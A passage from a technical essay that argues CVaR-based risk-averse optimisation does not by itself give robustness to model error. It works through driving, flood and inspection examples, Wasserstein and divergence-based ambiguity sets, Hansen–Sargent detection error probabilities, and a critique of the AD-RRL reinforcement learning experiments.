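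This is still a small constructed task, and its design favours the credal agent in two ways. First, the data are uneven. Even 1,000 clean observations per cell leave a crash probability of up to 0.0019 in each cell, or 4.6% over the whole detour, and Löhr and colleagues point out that the agent prefers the detour only if the detour's cells have enough observations. With only twenty per cell, the detour's worst-case crash probability would have been about 90%, and the agent would have had no reason to think it safer. Second, a crash was listed as a possible outcome for every cell from the start, so the agent only had to learn how often cars crash.

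Its rule nests two worst cases, the first over the models that the data leave plausible and the second, through CVaR, over the outcomes. Work from finance uses a similar construction. Because people often have to evaluate a risk measure when they only partly know the distribution, *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) looks for the highest value of the risk measure over all distributions consistent with the available information. This worst case over distributions would be unnecessary if the one inside the risk measure already covered errors in the distribution.

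### Agents without an explicit model

Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit model. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), for example, describes a driving policy that learns the distribution of returns for each action and picks the action with the best CVaR. A defender of CVaR could argue that such an agent has no nominal model that could be wrong, because its returns come from the world itself.

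The agent's model, in the sense that matters here, is the distribution of the returns it has collected. The agent estimates CVaR from N recorded costs by averaging the αN highest, with αN rounded up. That average can't exceed the highest cost on record. If sixty trips all had zero cost and α = 0.10, the agent averages six zeros and estimates a CVaR of zero.

The returns also come from the training environment, which may be a simulator or a different set of roads from the one where the agent will work. In that case, more data bring the centre of the set closer to the training environment, not to the agent's working environment. If the agent trains where it will work and keeps learning there, it will eventually record the crashes missing from its data, but it has to crash to record them.

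Löhr and colleagues also tested this in a simulated hospital. A program sees a patient's features and chooses whether to send the patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis gives a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy one gives a loss of 8. The number of septic patients with an unusual presentation in the training data varied from 0 to 120. One method, SQwash, trains a classifier directly on the worst fraction of its losses, with no separate model of the tail. It avoided the catastrophic decisions when the data contained some of the unusual cases, but with none it failed in the same way as an ordinary classifier. The credal method's CVaR hardly changed, at 6.9 with none of these cases and 6.4 with all 120.

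The comparison is imperfect because the credal method had some indirect exposure to the unusual patients. Löhr and colleagues set its threshold, which separates tail losses from the rest, on validation data in which these patients appear at their natural frequency. The SQwash result, which is the one that answers the objection, doesn't depend on this exposure.

The driving policy's designers also handle epistemic uncertainty separately from CVaR. They train an ensemble of networks, treat disagreement between them as a sign of this uncertainty, and use it to adjust a separate safety filter that corrects the policy's actions.

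### Models with noise everywhere

An engineer can easily remove zeros by adding a little randomness to every transition, or by counting one imaginary crash and one imaginary safe trip before looking at the data. After sixty clean trips, the second method gives an estimated crash probability of 1/62, or 1.6%. The CVaR at α = 0.10 is then about 16, which is sensible, so the repair works in this case.

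Adding noise works here because it happened to give the crash about the right probability. Suppose it gives the crash a probability of one in a million instead. At α = 0.10, the adversary can raise this to one in a hundred thousand, and the CVaR is 0.001. If the true probability is 1%, the expected cost is 1, a thousand times higher. The adversary could reach the true model only if α were 0.0001 or smaller. The noise solves the support problem, but the probability it gives the crash must also be large enough for the reweighting allowed by α to reach the true value.

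Standard noise models often make the problem far worse. Under a normal distribution, the probability of landing more than ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²³, and multiplying it by a hundred makes no practical difference.

Lowering α towards zero doesn't help, because noise everywhere makes crashes possible on the detour too. In the limit, both routes have a risk equal to the cost of a crash, so the agent has no basis for preferring either.

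A model can also include noise about the wrong things. The random moves in Chow and colleagues' route-planning experiment, for example, did not make the agent any less certain about where the obstacles were.

### Sets based on transport distance

Some ambiguity sets do include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes the nominal model leaves out. The best known use the Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) defines this as the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) compares to reshaping a pile of material. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance between the two outcomes, which the user has to specify. A Wasserstein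 ball of radius r contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of r from the centre.

Suppose that, on the shortcut, the distance between a safe trip and a crash is 1 and the estimated crash probability is 0. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the probability from safe trips to crashes, so the worst expected cost is 5. The ball contains exactly the crash probabilities from 0 to 5%, the same set as in the certificate based on sixty clean trips. In that sample, the adversary turns three of the sixty trips into crashes. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt show that when the centre is a sample and a worst distribution exists, the adversary can reach one by moving the sample points to worse places and splitting at most one of them in two. Under CVaR, the adversary can change only the weights of the points.

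The difference is visible in the formula for the worst case. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof that, under mild conditions and for any positive radius, it equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\omega\sim\hat{P}}\Big[\sup_{\omega}\big(c(\omega) - \lambda\, d(\hat\omega,\omega)\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

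where $c(\omega)$ is the cost of outcome ω and $d$ is the distance between outcomes. For each outcome that can occur under the nominal model, the adversary searches through *all* outcomes, including those with nominal probability zero, and pays a price λ per unit of distance. For the shortcut, the expression in braces is 0.05λ + max(0, 100 − λ). It is lowest at λ = 100, where it equals 5. The corresponding formula for CVaR, with the threshold η, contains an average over the nominal model and no such search.

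*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein balls for rare events because a ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome, as long as all distances are finite. It says that sets based on φ-divergences, a family of measures that compare two distributions through their density ratio, can't add unseen outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls this difference the crucial advantage of the Wasserstein distance. The claim about φ-divergences is too strong for the whole family, since the 2019 review notes that total variation distance, which belongs to it, can both add unseen outcomes and remove observed ones. The claim does hold for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a candidate from the nominal model and for CVaR.

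Transport distance also accounts for how similar outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with photographs, which they summarise by how many pixels have each shade of grey. A poor camera records a picture with too little contrast. The true picture has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, while a version so dark that few details are visible has a divergence of only 2.33. Any divergence-based set centred on the recorded picture that is large enough to contain the true picture must therefore contain the dark one. Wasserstein distance reverses the order, giving 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one. The divergence compares frequencies only within the same shade, so it doesn't account for the camera having shifted each pixel only to a nearby shade. The same is true of the density-ratio limit behind CVaR.

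But a Wasserstein ball is also centred on an estimate, and someone still has to justify its radius. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes two ways to choose it. A user can pick a constant that reflects their confidence in the estimate, but then they are assuming that the ball contains the true model. Or they can derive the radius from the condition that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated probability, which provides the justification a certificate needs.

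A radius chosen the second way depends on the sample size N, the confidence level, the number of dimensions m and how heavy the tails are. According to *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), such a radius is safe but can be pessimistic in high dimensions. When m is greater than two, it usually shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/m}$, so in ten dimensions halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

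The derivation also assumes that the data come from the distribution the agent will face. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that if someone has corrupted a fixed fraction of the records, a common type of Wasserstein ball around the data may not cover the true distribution, however large the sample, because a few extremely distant records can move the ball's centre far away. If the agent will work somewhere other than where the data come from, the radius also has to cover the difference between the two places. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), which considers sets made from several overlapping balls, notes that choosing the radii then requires prior knowledge of the bias, which is hard to obtain.

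The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the nominal model puts all its probability on the number 0, and the cost is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case cost is 0 at radius zero but 1 at any positive radius, because the adversary can move all the probability a tiny distance away. On the shortcut, if the designers had set the distance between a safe trip and a crash to 100 instead of 1, a radius of 0.05 would allow a crash probability of only 0.05%.

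### When the centre is right

Having an estimate at the centre is not a defect in itself. The credal sets in the driving task are also centred on an estimate and also use a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in the opposite direction, averaging the logarithm of the density ratio under the estimate instead of under the candidate. An outcome that the estimate rules out then contributes nothing to the average, so a candidate may give it some probability, up to a limit that depends on the number of observations. In the set behind CVaR, every candidate must give such an outcome zero probability, and the size of the set does not depend on the number of observations.

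If the nominal model is accurate, it is the right centre for the ambiguity set, and CVaR works as intended. Suppose the agent has a record of 100,000 trips under the same conditions, with 1,000 crashes. Its estimated crash rate of 1% is accurate to within about 0.06 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The CVaR of the shortcut at α = 0.10 is therefore 10, give or take 0.6, and the agent can rely on this figure as the average over the worst tenth of its trips.

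A wider ambiguity set would only make this agent worse off. If it discarded the record and planned for a crash probability of 5%, the lowest probability that sixty crash-free trips can rule out, the CVaR of the shortcut would be 50. It would then take the detour and lose 20 per trip instead of an average of 1.

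## The risk level, not the model error, fixes the size of the set

An agent with 100,000 recorded trips and 1,000 crashes estimates the crash probability on the shortcut at 1%, and so does an agent with 100 trips and one crash. At 95% confidence, the first agent can rule out crash probabilities above about 1.05%, and the second only those above about 4.7%. Yet if both agents use CVaR at α = 0.10, they have the same ambiguity set, which contains every crash probability from 0 to 10%. An engineer who guesses 1% without any data gets this set too.

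The user sets the size of the set by choosing α, because the density ratio is limited to 1/α. New data can move the centre of the set, but the amount of data doesn't change its width. In the credal sets of Löhr and colleagues, by contrast, ten times as much evidence makes the radius ten times smaller.

### A crash probability of 30%

Suppose the agent's record comes from the summer and the road has since iced over, so that 30% of trips on the shortcut now end in a crash. A crash is 30 times as likely under the true model as under the nominal one, but α = 0.10 allows a factor of at most 10. The agent computes a CVaR of 10 for the shortcut and takes it, although its average cost is now 30 and the detour's is 20.

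For the set to include the true model, α has to be 1/30 or lower. The CVaR of the shortcut is then at least 30 and the agent takes the detour. (It already does so at any α below 0.05. Between 1/30 and 0.05 it makes the right decision, even though its bound on the cost of the shortcut is wrong.)

But an agent with α = 1/30 also takes the detour when its estimate of 1% is correct, and then it accepts a cost of 20 to avoid an expected cost of 1. Its calculation is the same whether or not the estimate is correct, because the nominal model and α are the same. Compared with α = 0.10, the lower level reduces the expected cost by 10 per trip on the icy road and increases it by 19 per trip on the clear one. If the agent cares only about the average cost and these are the only two possibilities, the lower level is better only if the chance of ice is above 19/29, or about 66%, and estimating that chance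 requires knowledge about the road.

### A shifted bell curve

On the shortcut, some α is always small enough because there are only two outcomes and the nominal model gives both a positive probability. With a continuous range of outcomes, there may be no such α.

Let x be the highest level of a river in a year, measured in standard deviations from its past average. The nominal model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The river has since risen, and the true distribution has mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The density ratio of the true model to the nominal one is

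$$\frac{p^*(x)}{\hat p(x)} = e^{\,x - 1/2},$$

which grows without limit as x increases. It passes 10 at x ≈ 2.8 and 1,000 at x ≈ 7.4. Whatever α the user chooses, the ratio exceeds 1/α somewhere, so the true model is never in the set.

Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) make this point more generally in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*. CVaR's uncertainty set excludes every distribution with a heavier tail of losses than the nominal one, where "heavier" means that the ratio of its density to the nominal density goes to infinity. They add that in finance, heavy-tailed losses are often the danger one most wants protection against.

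Whether the exclusion matters depends on the cost. Suppose first that the cost is x, so that each extra standard deviation of water does the same damage. The nominal CVaR at α = 0.10 is 1.755 and the true expected cost is 1, so the bound still holds. To compute CVaR, the adversary multiplies the probability of every outcome above the 90% quantile (1.28) by ten, whereas the true model makes outcomes near that quantile only about 2.2 times as likely. This difference more than makes up for the extreme outcomes, where the true ratio is above ten.

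Suppose that a flood wall holds back the river up to x = 4, and that the cost is 1 if the water goes over it and 0 otherwise. The nominal probability of a flood is about 0.00003. At α = 0.05, the nominal CVaR is twenty times that, or about 0.00063. The true expected cost equals the true probability of a flood, which is about 0.00135, more than twice the supposed upper bound. The bound holds only if α is below about 0.023. For a wall at x = 6, α must be below about 0.0034, and higher walls require still smaller values. So the bound fails for rare, severe events, which are the usual reason for choosing CVaR.

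A set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can include the shifted river. The true model's divergence from the nominal one is only 0.5, and entropic value-at-risk at α = 0.10 allows a divergence of up to 2.3. But such sets can be too large for other problems. Jin and colleagues show that if the nominal distribution of losses is log-normal, a common choice for quantities that are never negative, the worst CVaR over such a set is infinite at every positive radius. They propose fitting the shape of the set to both the risk measure and the tail of the nominal model. In the log-normal case, certain polynomial divergences give a finite answer.

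### Small errors over a long run

In a task with many steps, the set can also exclude a model that is nearly right at every step. Static CVaR has a single budget of 1/α for the whole trajectory, and a real model's errors use it up as the task gets longer. Chow and colleagues consider the single budget an advantage because it prevents the worst case from happening at every step.

At α = 0.05 the budget is 20. Suppose the true model makes some transition 5% more likely than the nominal model, and this transition can occur at every step. On the trajectory where it always occurs, the density ratio after T steps is 1.05^T. This is 19.6 at step 61 and 20.6 at step 62, so from then on the true model is outside the set. For a task of 200 steps, α would have to be about 0.00006 for the set to include the true model.

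The guarantee no longer holds when the true model is outside the set, but the true average cost may still be below the nominal CVaR. Suppose a robot slips on 2.1% of its steps when its model says 2%, and the cost is the number of slips. Over 62 steps, the only trajectory that exceeds the budget is the one where the robot slips on every step, which will never happen in practice. The nominal CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 3.9 slips, well above the true average of 1.3.

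The error does matter when the cost depends on the same thing happening at every step. Suppose a leak causes damage of 100 only if a series of independent inspections all miss it. In the model, each inspection has a 90% chance of missing the leak, while the true chance is 94.5%, again 5% higher. With 62 inspections, the nominal CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.9 and the true expected cost is 3.0, so the bound fails slightly. With 124 inspections, the nominal CVaR is about 0.004 and the true expected cost is 0.09, more than twenty times as high.

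Nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step, avoids this problem. A level of 1/1.05 (about 0.95) lets the adversary raise probabilities by a factor of up to 1.05 at each step. For the leak, this gives exactly the true expected cost, however many inspections there are. So a user who knows that the model is off by at most 5% per step can cover that error with a nearly risk-neutral level. The drawback is that the adversary may make the error in the most harmful direction at every step.

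### One budget for two dangers

Even when the true model is in the set, the budget of 1/α can't fully cover both model error and bad luck, as the conditional bound showed.

Let β be the level at which the user wants protection from bad luck in the real world, and suppose the true model makes no outcome more than κ times as likely as the nominal model does. The argument behind the conditional bound, with κ/β in place of 1/α, then gives

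$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{P^*}_{\beta}(X) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}^{\hat P}_{\beta/\kappa}(X).$$

With β = 0.05 and κ = 4, for example, the agent has to plan at level 0.0125.

Jin and colleagues build this division into their method. They use one divergence to define the risk measure and a second to define a set of models around the nominal one, then take the worst value of the risk measure over that set. If both divergences cap the density ratio, at 1/β for the risk measure and at κ for the models, this worst value is exactly the nominal CVaR at level β/κ. The inequality above therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the true model.

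In practice, CVaR is harder to estimate at the lower level. Out of 1,000 recorded trips, CVaR at level 0.05 averages the worst 50, while at level 0.0125 it averages only 13. Löhr and colleagues note that estimates are most prone to error in the tail of the loss distribution, where CVaR is also most sensitive to error. So when the agent lowers α to allow for a fourfold error, it relies more on the part of the distribution where the error may well be larger than that.

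### Risk aversion as doubt about the model

Economics offers a serious case for reading risk aversion as doubt about the model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to economic decisions. Robust control is a branch of engineering that studies controllers that tolerate modelling errors. Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker has one "approximating model", which corresponds to the nominal model, and considers it a good approximation but not the truth. The decision-maker therefore looks for decisions that also work reasonably well under nearby models.

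In their most common formulation, an adversary may choose any distribution Q but pays a penalty that grows with its distance from the nominal model. For a single random cost, the decision-maker's worst case is

$$\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \theta\, D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Big\} \;=\; \theta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{X/\theta}\big],$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and θ sets how expensive it is to distort the model. A large θ means little doubt.

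The left-hand side describes someone who fears that the model is wrong. The right-hand side uses only the nominal model and describes someone who trusts it completely but gives large costs extra weight through the exponential. Economists and control theorists call this second attitude risk-sensitive. On the shortcut with θ = 30, the adversary raises the crash probability from 1% to 22%. The expected cost is then 22.1, and subtracting the penalty of 14.9 leaves 7.2. The exponential formula gives the same value without an adversary. Both people take the shortcut, and both switch to the detour when θ falls below about 19.

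Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, derive the same equivalence for decisions over time. When the world changes smoothly, driven by Brownian motion, the adjustment is a penalty on the variance of future value, with weight 1/(2θ). This penalty can be read as a dislike of variance, as a fear that the average is worse than in the model, or as confident belief in a pessimistic model, with no special dislike of risk.

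Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, compare the penalty with an ambiguity set that lets the adversary choose any model within a fixed divergence of the nominal one. The two versions rank some plans differently, but for each size of the set there is a θ that leads to the same decision. So choosing θ, like choosing α, amounts to choosing the size of a set.

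So far this supports the inference from CVaR to robustness no better than the duality theorem did, because the equations again don't depend on how good the model is. Hansen and Sargent add a method for choosing θ.

### What the data could have detected

Their method measures how easily someone could tell the worst-case model from the approximating model, given as much data as the decision-maker has. The user picks a θ, solves the decision problem and notes the worst-case model the adversary chose. The user then imagines a record of N observations that is equally likely to come from either model. A statistician picks the model under which the record is more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one.

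This probability is close to 0.5 if the two models are practically identical and close to 0 if they are very different. It is unreasonable to fear a worst case that the data would almost certainly have ruled out, so the user raises θ until the error probability is high enough. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), following earlier work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, accepts values of 0.2 or more. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent present the method as a way to keep to "empirically plausible amounts of robustness".

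Anderson and colleagues calculate the error probabilities for 200 quarters of economic data, when the adversary shifts the average of each quarter's shock by a constant number of standard deviations. A shift of 0.10 gives an error probability of 24%, 0.20 gives 8%, and 0.40 gives 0.2%. In this case, a shift half as large is equally hard to detect with four times as much data. The set of reasonable fears therefore shrinks as data accumulates, while the CVaR set does not.

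The method also limits how much doubt about the model can explain. One example is the equity premium, the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe assets. Standard models with plausible risk aversion explain only a small part of it. In Anderson and colleagues' analysis, investors who doubt their model require an extra reward per unit of risk, equal to the size of the shift. The observed reward is about 0.25 per quarter. A shift that large would have an error probability of only about 4%, compared with 20% for a shift of 0.12. Anderson and colleagues conclude that plausible doubt can explain a substantial part of the premium but not all of it, although an unrestricted choice of θ could have explained it all.

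This use of θ depends on reading it as doubt. Anderson and colleagues say that θ should then change when the decision-maker moves to a different environment, because the same θ can produce an obvious distortion in one environment and a subtle one in another. If θ instead measured a taste for avoiding risk, it should presumably stay the same. In their example, a fixed θ leads to a worst case that is easier to detect when economic growth is persistent than when it is independent from one period to the next. A CVaR user's claim that α represents model error can therefore be tested by checking whether α changes when the data change.

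The table shows the calculation for the shortcut, assuming a nominal crash probability of 1%. It lists the highest crash probability that still has a detection error of about 20%, and the α at which the CVaR adversary would choose that probability.

| Trips on record | Highest crash probability that passes | Matching α |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.5% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.6 |

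An α of 0.10 is thus a fair expression of doubt after about ten trips and far too pessimistic after a thousand.

For continuous costs, common values of α are even harder to defend in this way. In the CVaR worst case, every run falls in the worst fraction α of outcomes under the nominal model. The nominal model produces n such runs in a row with probability αⁿ, and the two models can be confused only when this happens, so the detection error is αⁿ/2. At α = 0.05, the error is 2.5% after a single run. For the error to be 20% after a hundred runs, α must be about 0.99, which is almost risk-neutral. The bound also covers less extreme models in the set, which may still be plausible, but at common values of α the agent plans for a worst-case model that can already be ruled out from its past runs.

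The CVaR set also leaves out models that no one could reliably tell apart from the assumed one. If the river's average has risen by only 0.01 standard deviations, the density ratio is unbounded, so the true model is outside the set at every α. Even with 200 years of data, a statistician choosing between the two models would pick the wrong one 47% of the time.

### Limits of the defence

Detection error probabilities connect the size of the set only loosely to evidence. The threshold of 0.2 is a convention, and the calculation uses the length of the record but not its contents, so someone still has to check that the approximating model fits the data. In Hansen and Sargent's version, the worst case also depends on the decision, so two decisions based on the same data can lead to different amounts of doubt. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead chooses one size for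 each model, such that no model in the neighbourhood has a detection error below the chosen value. The user can then compare different estimators against the same set.

Hansen and colleagues require every alternative model to give zero probability to any outcome that the nominal model rules out over a finite period, as CVaR does. They say this captures the idea that the alternatives are hard to detect, but when events are rare it can exclude models that are hard to detect. For example, if the nominal crash probability is zero, the requirement excludes a model with a crash probability of 1%, even though the detection error between the two is 27% with sixty trips on record.

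A more basic limit is that the method assumes the data come from the world in which the agent will act, because it considers only errors that the data might have missed. In the icy road example, a crash probability of 30% passes the 0.2 threshold only if the record contains no more than two trips. With a longer record, an agent that calibrates its doubt this way assumes it would have noticed a risk that high. That would be correct if the trips had been on the icy road, but they all took place in the summer.

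*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a review of research on inflation and monetary policy, describes a similar objection from economics. Levin and Williams (2003) criticised studies that assume the true economy lies close to a single reference model. They thought the robustness of the resulting policies might be "somewhat illusory", because policymakers face much more uncertainty than those studies allow for. The review also shows that the form of the uncertainty can matter more than its amount. Under an older approach due to Brainard, a central bank responds more weakly than it would if it trusted its model, while under robust control it responds more strongly. Onatski and Williams suggested that the stronger response probably came from formulations that give too much weight to uncertainty about slow movements in the economy.

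*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes doubt about how much weight to give each model on a list from doubt about whether any model on the list is correct. The two are easy to confuse when a single parameter represents both. More data from the same source can help with both, but neither is the same as a dislike of variable outcomes.

### Attitude or evidence

Decision theory has a well-known rule that looks even more like a direct statement of doubt. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied a decision-maker who has a whole set C of probability distributions and judges each option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

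$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP .$$

Bäuerle and Rieder used this rule to explain the choice between Ellsberg's urns. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's preferences between options and prove that if these satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if they had a set of distributions C. This set need not be the distributions that the evidence leaves open.

Most of the axioms are standard requirements, such as complete and transitive preferences. The two special ones are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Certainty independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the person's preference between them. Together, the axioms determine the set C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between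 everything.

The set can therefore differ between people with the same information. Suppose Anna and Ben both know only that urn B holds 100 balls, each red or black, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Anna would pay up to 40 euros for a bet that wins 100 euros on black, and the same for a bet on red. Her set contains every share of black balls from 40% to 60%. Ben would pay up to 50 euros for each bet, so his set contains only a share of 50%. The evidence allows anything from 0 to 100 black balls, so both sets leave out possibilities that the evidence allows. Hansen and colleagues note that the theory leaves open how to specify the set in a particular application, and Anderson and colleagues present detection error probabilities as a way to specify it.

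An agent that minimises CVaR fits the maxmin rule, with utility equal to minus the cost. An observer who saw enough of its choices could recover the set C, which would contain every distribution whose density relative to the nominal model is at most 1/α. But the observer couldn't conclude that the agent had any reason to consider those distributions possible. The agent might be certain that its model was correct and simply dislike large losses.

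Jin and colleagues touch on this when they discuss Bertsimas and Brown's earlier proposal to build ambiguity sets from coherent risk measures. They call the approach theoretically sound but observe that it requires eliciting the decision-maker's risk preference. Asking people which gambles they would accept can show how much they dislike losses, but it can't show whether the model is wrong, for example because the road has iced over.

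### Choosing α to match the model error

A user who wants α to represent model error needs a justified limit κ on the density ratio and a level β at which they want protection from bad luck. They then plan at α = β/κ. For the agent with one crash in a hundred trips, the record supports a κ of about 4.7. If only the average cost matters, β is 1 and α is about 0.21. For protection at level 0.05, α is about 0.011. With 1,000 crashes in 100,000 trips, κ is about 1.05, and the corresponding values of α are about 0.95 and 0.048.

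The duality theorem gives the α that corresponds to a given κ, which is the last step of this procedure. It can't be used to choose κ, because it holds for every α and every nominal model, whether or not the model is accurate.

The shortcut is also an unusually easy case, because a count of crashes is enough to limit the density ratio. A record of past river levels, however long, could not limit it on its own, because even a tiny rise in the average level makes the ratio unbounded. The user would have to add an assumption about the shape of the tail or measure the model's error in some other way.

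## What experiments with risk-averse optimisation show

Risk-averse training may work in practice even though the duality theorem doesn't establish robustness. Chow and colleagues' planner failed far less often after the obstacles had moved, and a policy can be useful without a proven bound. The evidence that such training works has to come from experiments, and the first thing to check in each experiment is what it compares.

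### Training on difficult trajectories

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* introduces AD-RRL, an algorithm that trains a policy on trajectories generated by a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, until the result resembles its training data. AD-RRL shifts each step slightly towards a lower predicted return, so the policy trains on harder trajectories than the model would normally generate. The algorithm then collects new data in the training environment and repeats the cycle.

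The researchers used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. They trained AD-RRL for 1.5 million steps with fixed physics, then changed the mass, friction, gravity or actuator strength and measured the return. They compared it with six other methods:

- PolyGRAD, the diffusion-based method that AD-RRL extends, has no adversary.
- CPPO adds a limit on CVaR to PPO, a standard risk-neutral algorithm.
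- PPO and TRPO are risk-neutral.
- DR-PPO trains PPO on physical parameters drawn at random from a range.
- M2TD3 trains for the worst physical parameters in a range.

The table gives the mean return with the original physics, plus or minus one standard error, for four of the tasks. On the fifth, balancing a pole on a cart, four of the methods reached the maximum score.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
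|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −4.0 ± 0.1 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.5 ± 0.1 |
| CPPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.1 ± 0.3 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.2 ± 0.6 |
| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.2 ± 0.9 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.8 ± 1.4 |
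| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.3 ± 5.8 |

These numbers measure how well each method learned the original task. The paper presents the returns under changed physics only as curves. In most of those tests AD-RRL had higher returns than the other methods, and in the rest it was usually about level with the best. This improvement didn't come with a worse result on the original physics.

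The returns under the original physics affect how to read the curves. If AD-RRL earns more with a heavier Walker, part of the reason may be that it walks better at any weight. M2TD3 scored only 362 on the original Hopper, so it had barely learned the task, and beating it on a heavier Hopper is no evidence of robustness. The comparison with PolyGRAD on Hopper is more informative, because PolyGRAD scores slightly higher than AD-RRL under the original physics but lower when the physics change.

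PPO and TRPO were surprisingly stable under changed physics, which the researchers attributed to well-tuned implementations. A policy can therefore tolerate a fair amount of change without any risk measure. A CVaR term also doesn't guarantee a strong result. CPPO's mean return on the original physics was lower than PPO's on four of the five tasks, though the differences are within the noise and the two methods came from different code libraries.

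In a second round, the model-free methods (all except AD-RRL and PolyGRAD) got twice as many training steps. AD-RRL still matched or beat the other methods on average, but on Walker, M2TD3 had the same return under the original physics and overtook it under changed physics. Some methods became less robust with more training, including DR-PPO on Hopper and Walker. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

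### What the comparison isolates

AD-RRL uses PolyGRAD's policy network and training procedure, and adds the adversarial shift and a second network that predicts returns. Comparing the two therefore gives good evidence that the shift helps, but it doesn't show that CVaR is the reason. The ablation study varies the number of training steps, not α, and the lists of hyperparameters don't include α. A useful control would shift the trajectories equally far in random directions. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from variety in the training data and not from aiming at low returns.

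The adversary in AD-RRL also differs slightly from the CVaR adversary. Its budget of 1/α applies separately to each ten-step trajectory, whereas an episode of the pole-balancing task can last 1,000 steps.

The mathematics also has a gap, and the method doesn't keep the density ratio below 1/α. Each of the N denoising steps draws from a bell curve, and the adversary moves its centre by s standard deviations. At x standard deviations from the old centre in that direction, the density ratio is $e^{sx - s^2/2}$. The algorithm chooses s so that the ratio at the new centre, $e^{s^2/2}$, equals $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$, and the proof treats this as the maximum. But at x = 2s the ratio is the cube of that value, and it keeps growing with x, just as it did for the river whose average level had risen.

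This choice of s does limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each step contributes $s^2/2 = \tfrac{1}{N}\ln(1/\alpha)$, so all N steps together contribute at most ln(1/α), which is the limit for entropic value-at-risk. Apart from details of the implementation, AD-RRL trains against an adversary from the larger set that entropic value-at-risk allows.

Neither set includes the changed physics if the training simulator is the nominal model. MuJoCo is deterministic, so each action in a given state leads to one next state. With a heavier body, the same action leads to a different state, which has zero probability under the original simulator. The diffusion model assigns some probability to nearby transitions, but the method doesn't ensure that this probability is high enough. The gain more likely comes from training the policy to recover from awkward states it would otherwise rarely visit.

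AD-RRL's returns also fell when the changes were extreme, for instance when the cart under the pole was much heavier. The researchers hypothesise that the generated trajectories, though difficult, remain plausible under the training dynamics, so the ones that matter under extreme physics seldom appear. This is consistent with the method, since the adversary can only reweight what its model already generates.

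### Choosing the option with the luckiest record

AD-RRL could generate as many trajectories as it needed. But an agent that estimates the tail from a fixed dataset is vulnerable to the selection effect that probably misled the point-estimate planner on the larger driving map.

Suppose there are 100 roads across town, each with a crash probability of 6%, and an agent has a record of sixty trips on each. Any one road has no recorded crashes with probability 2.4%, so the chance that at least one road has none is about 92%. In that case, if the agent minimises estimated CVaR, it chooses a road with no recorded crashes and an estimated CVaR of 0. The road's true CVaR at α = 0.10 is 60.

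The same selection effect occurs when an agent minimises the estimated average cost instead of CVaR. The agent picks the same road, but its estimate is wrong by 6 instead of 60. The certificate based on sixty clean trips supports a crash probability of at most 5% for a road chosen in advance, but not for one chosen out of a hundred because its record was clean. To certify that road, the agent would need fresh trips on it.

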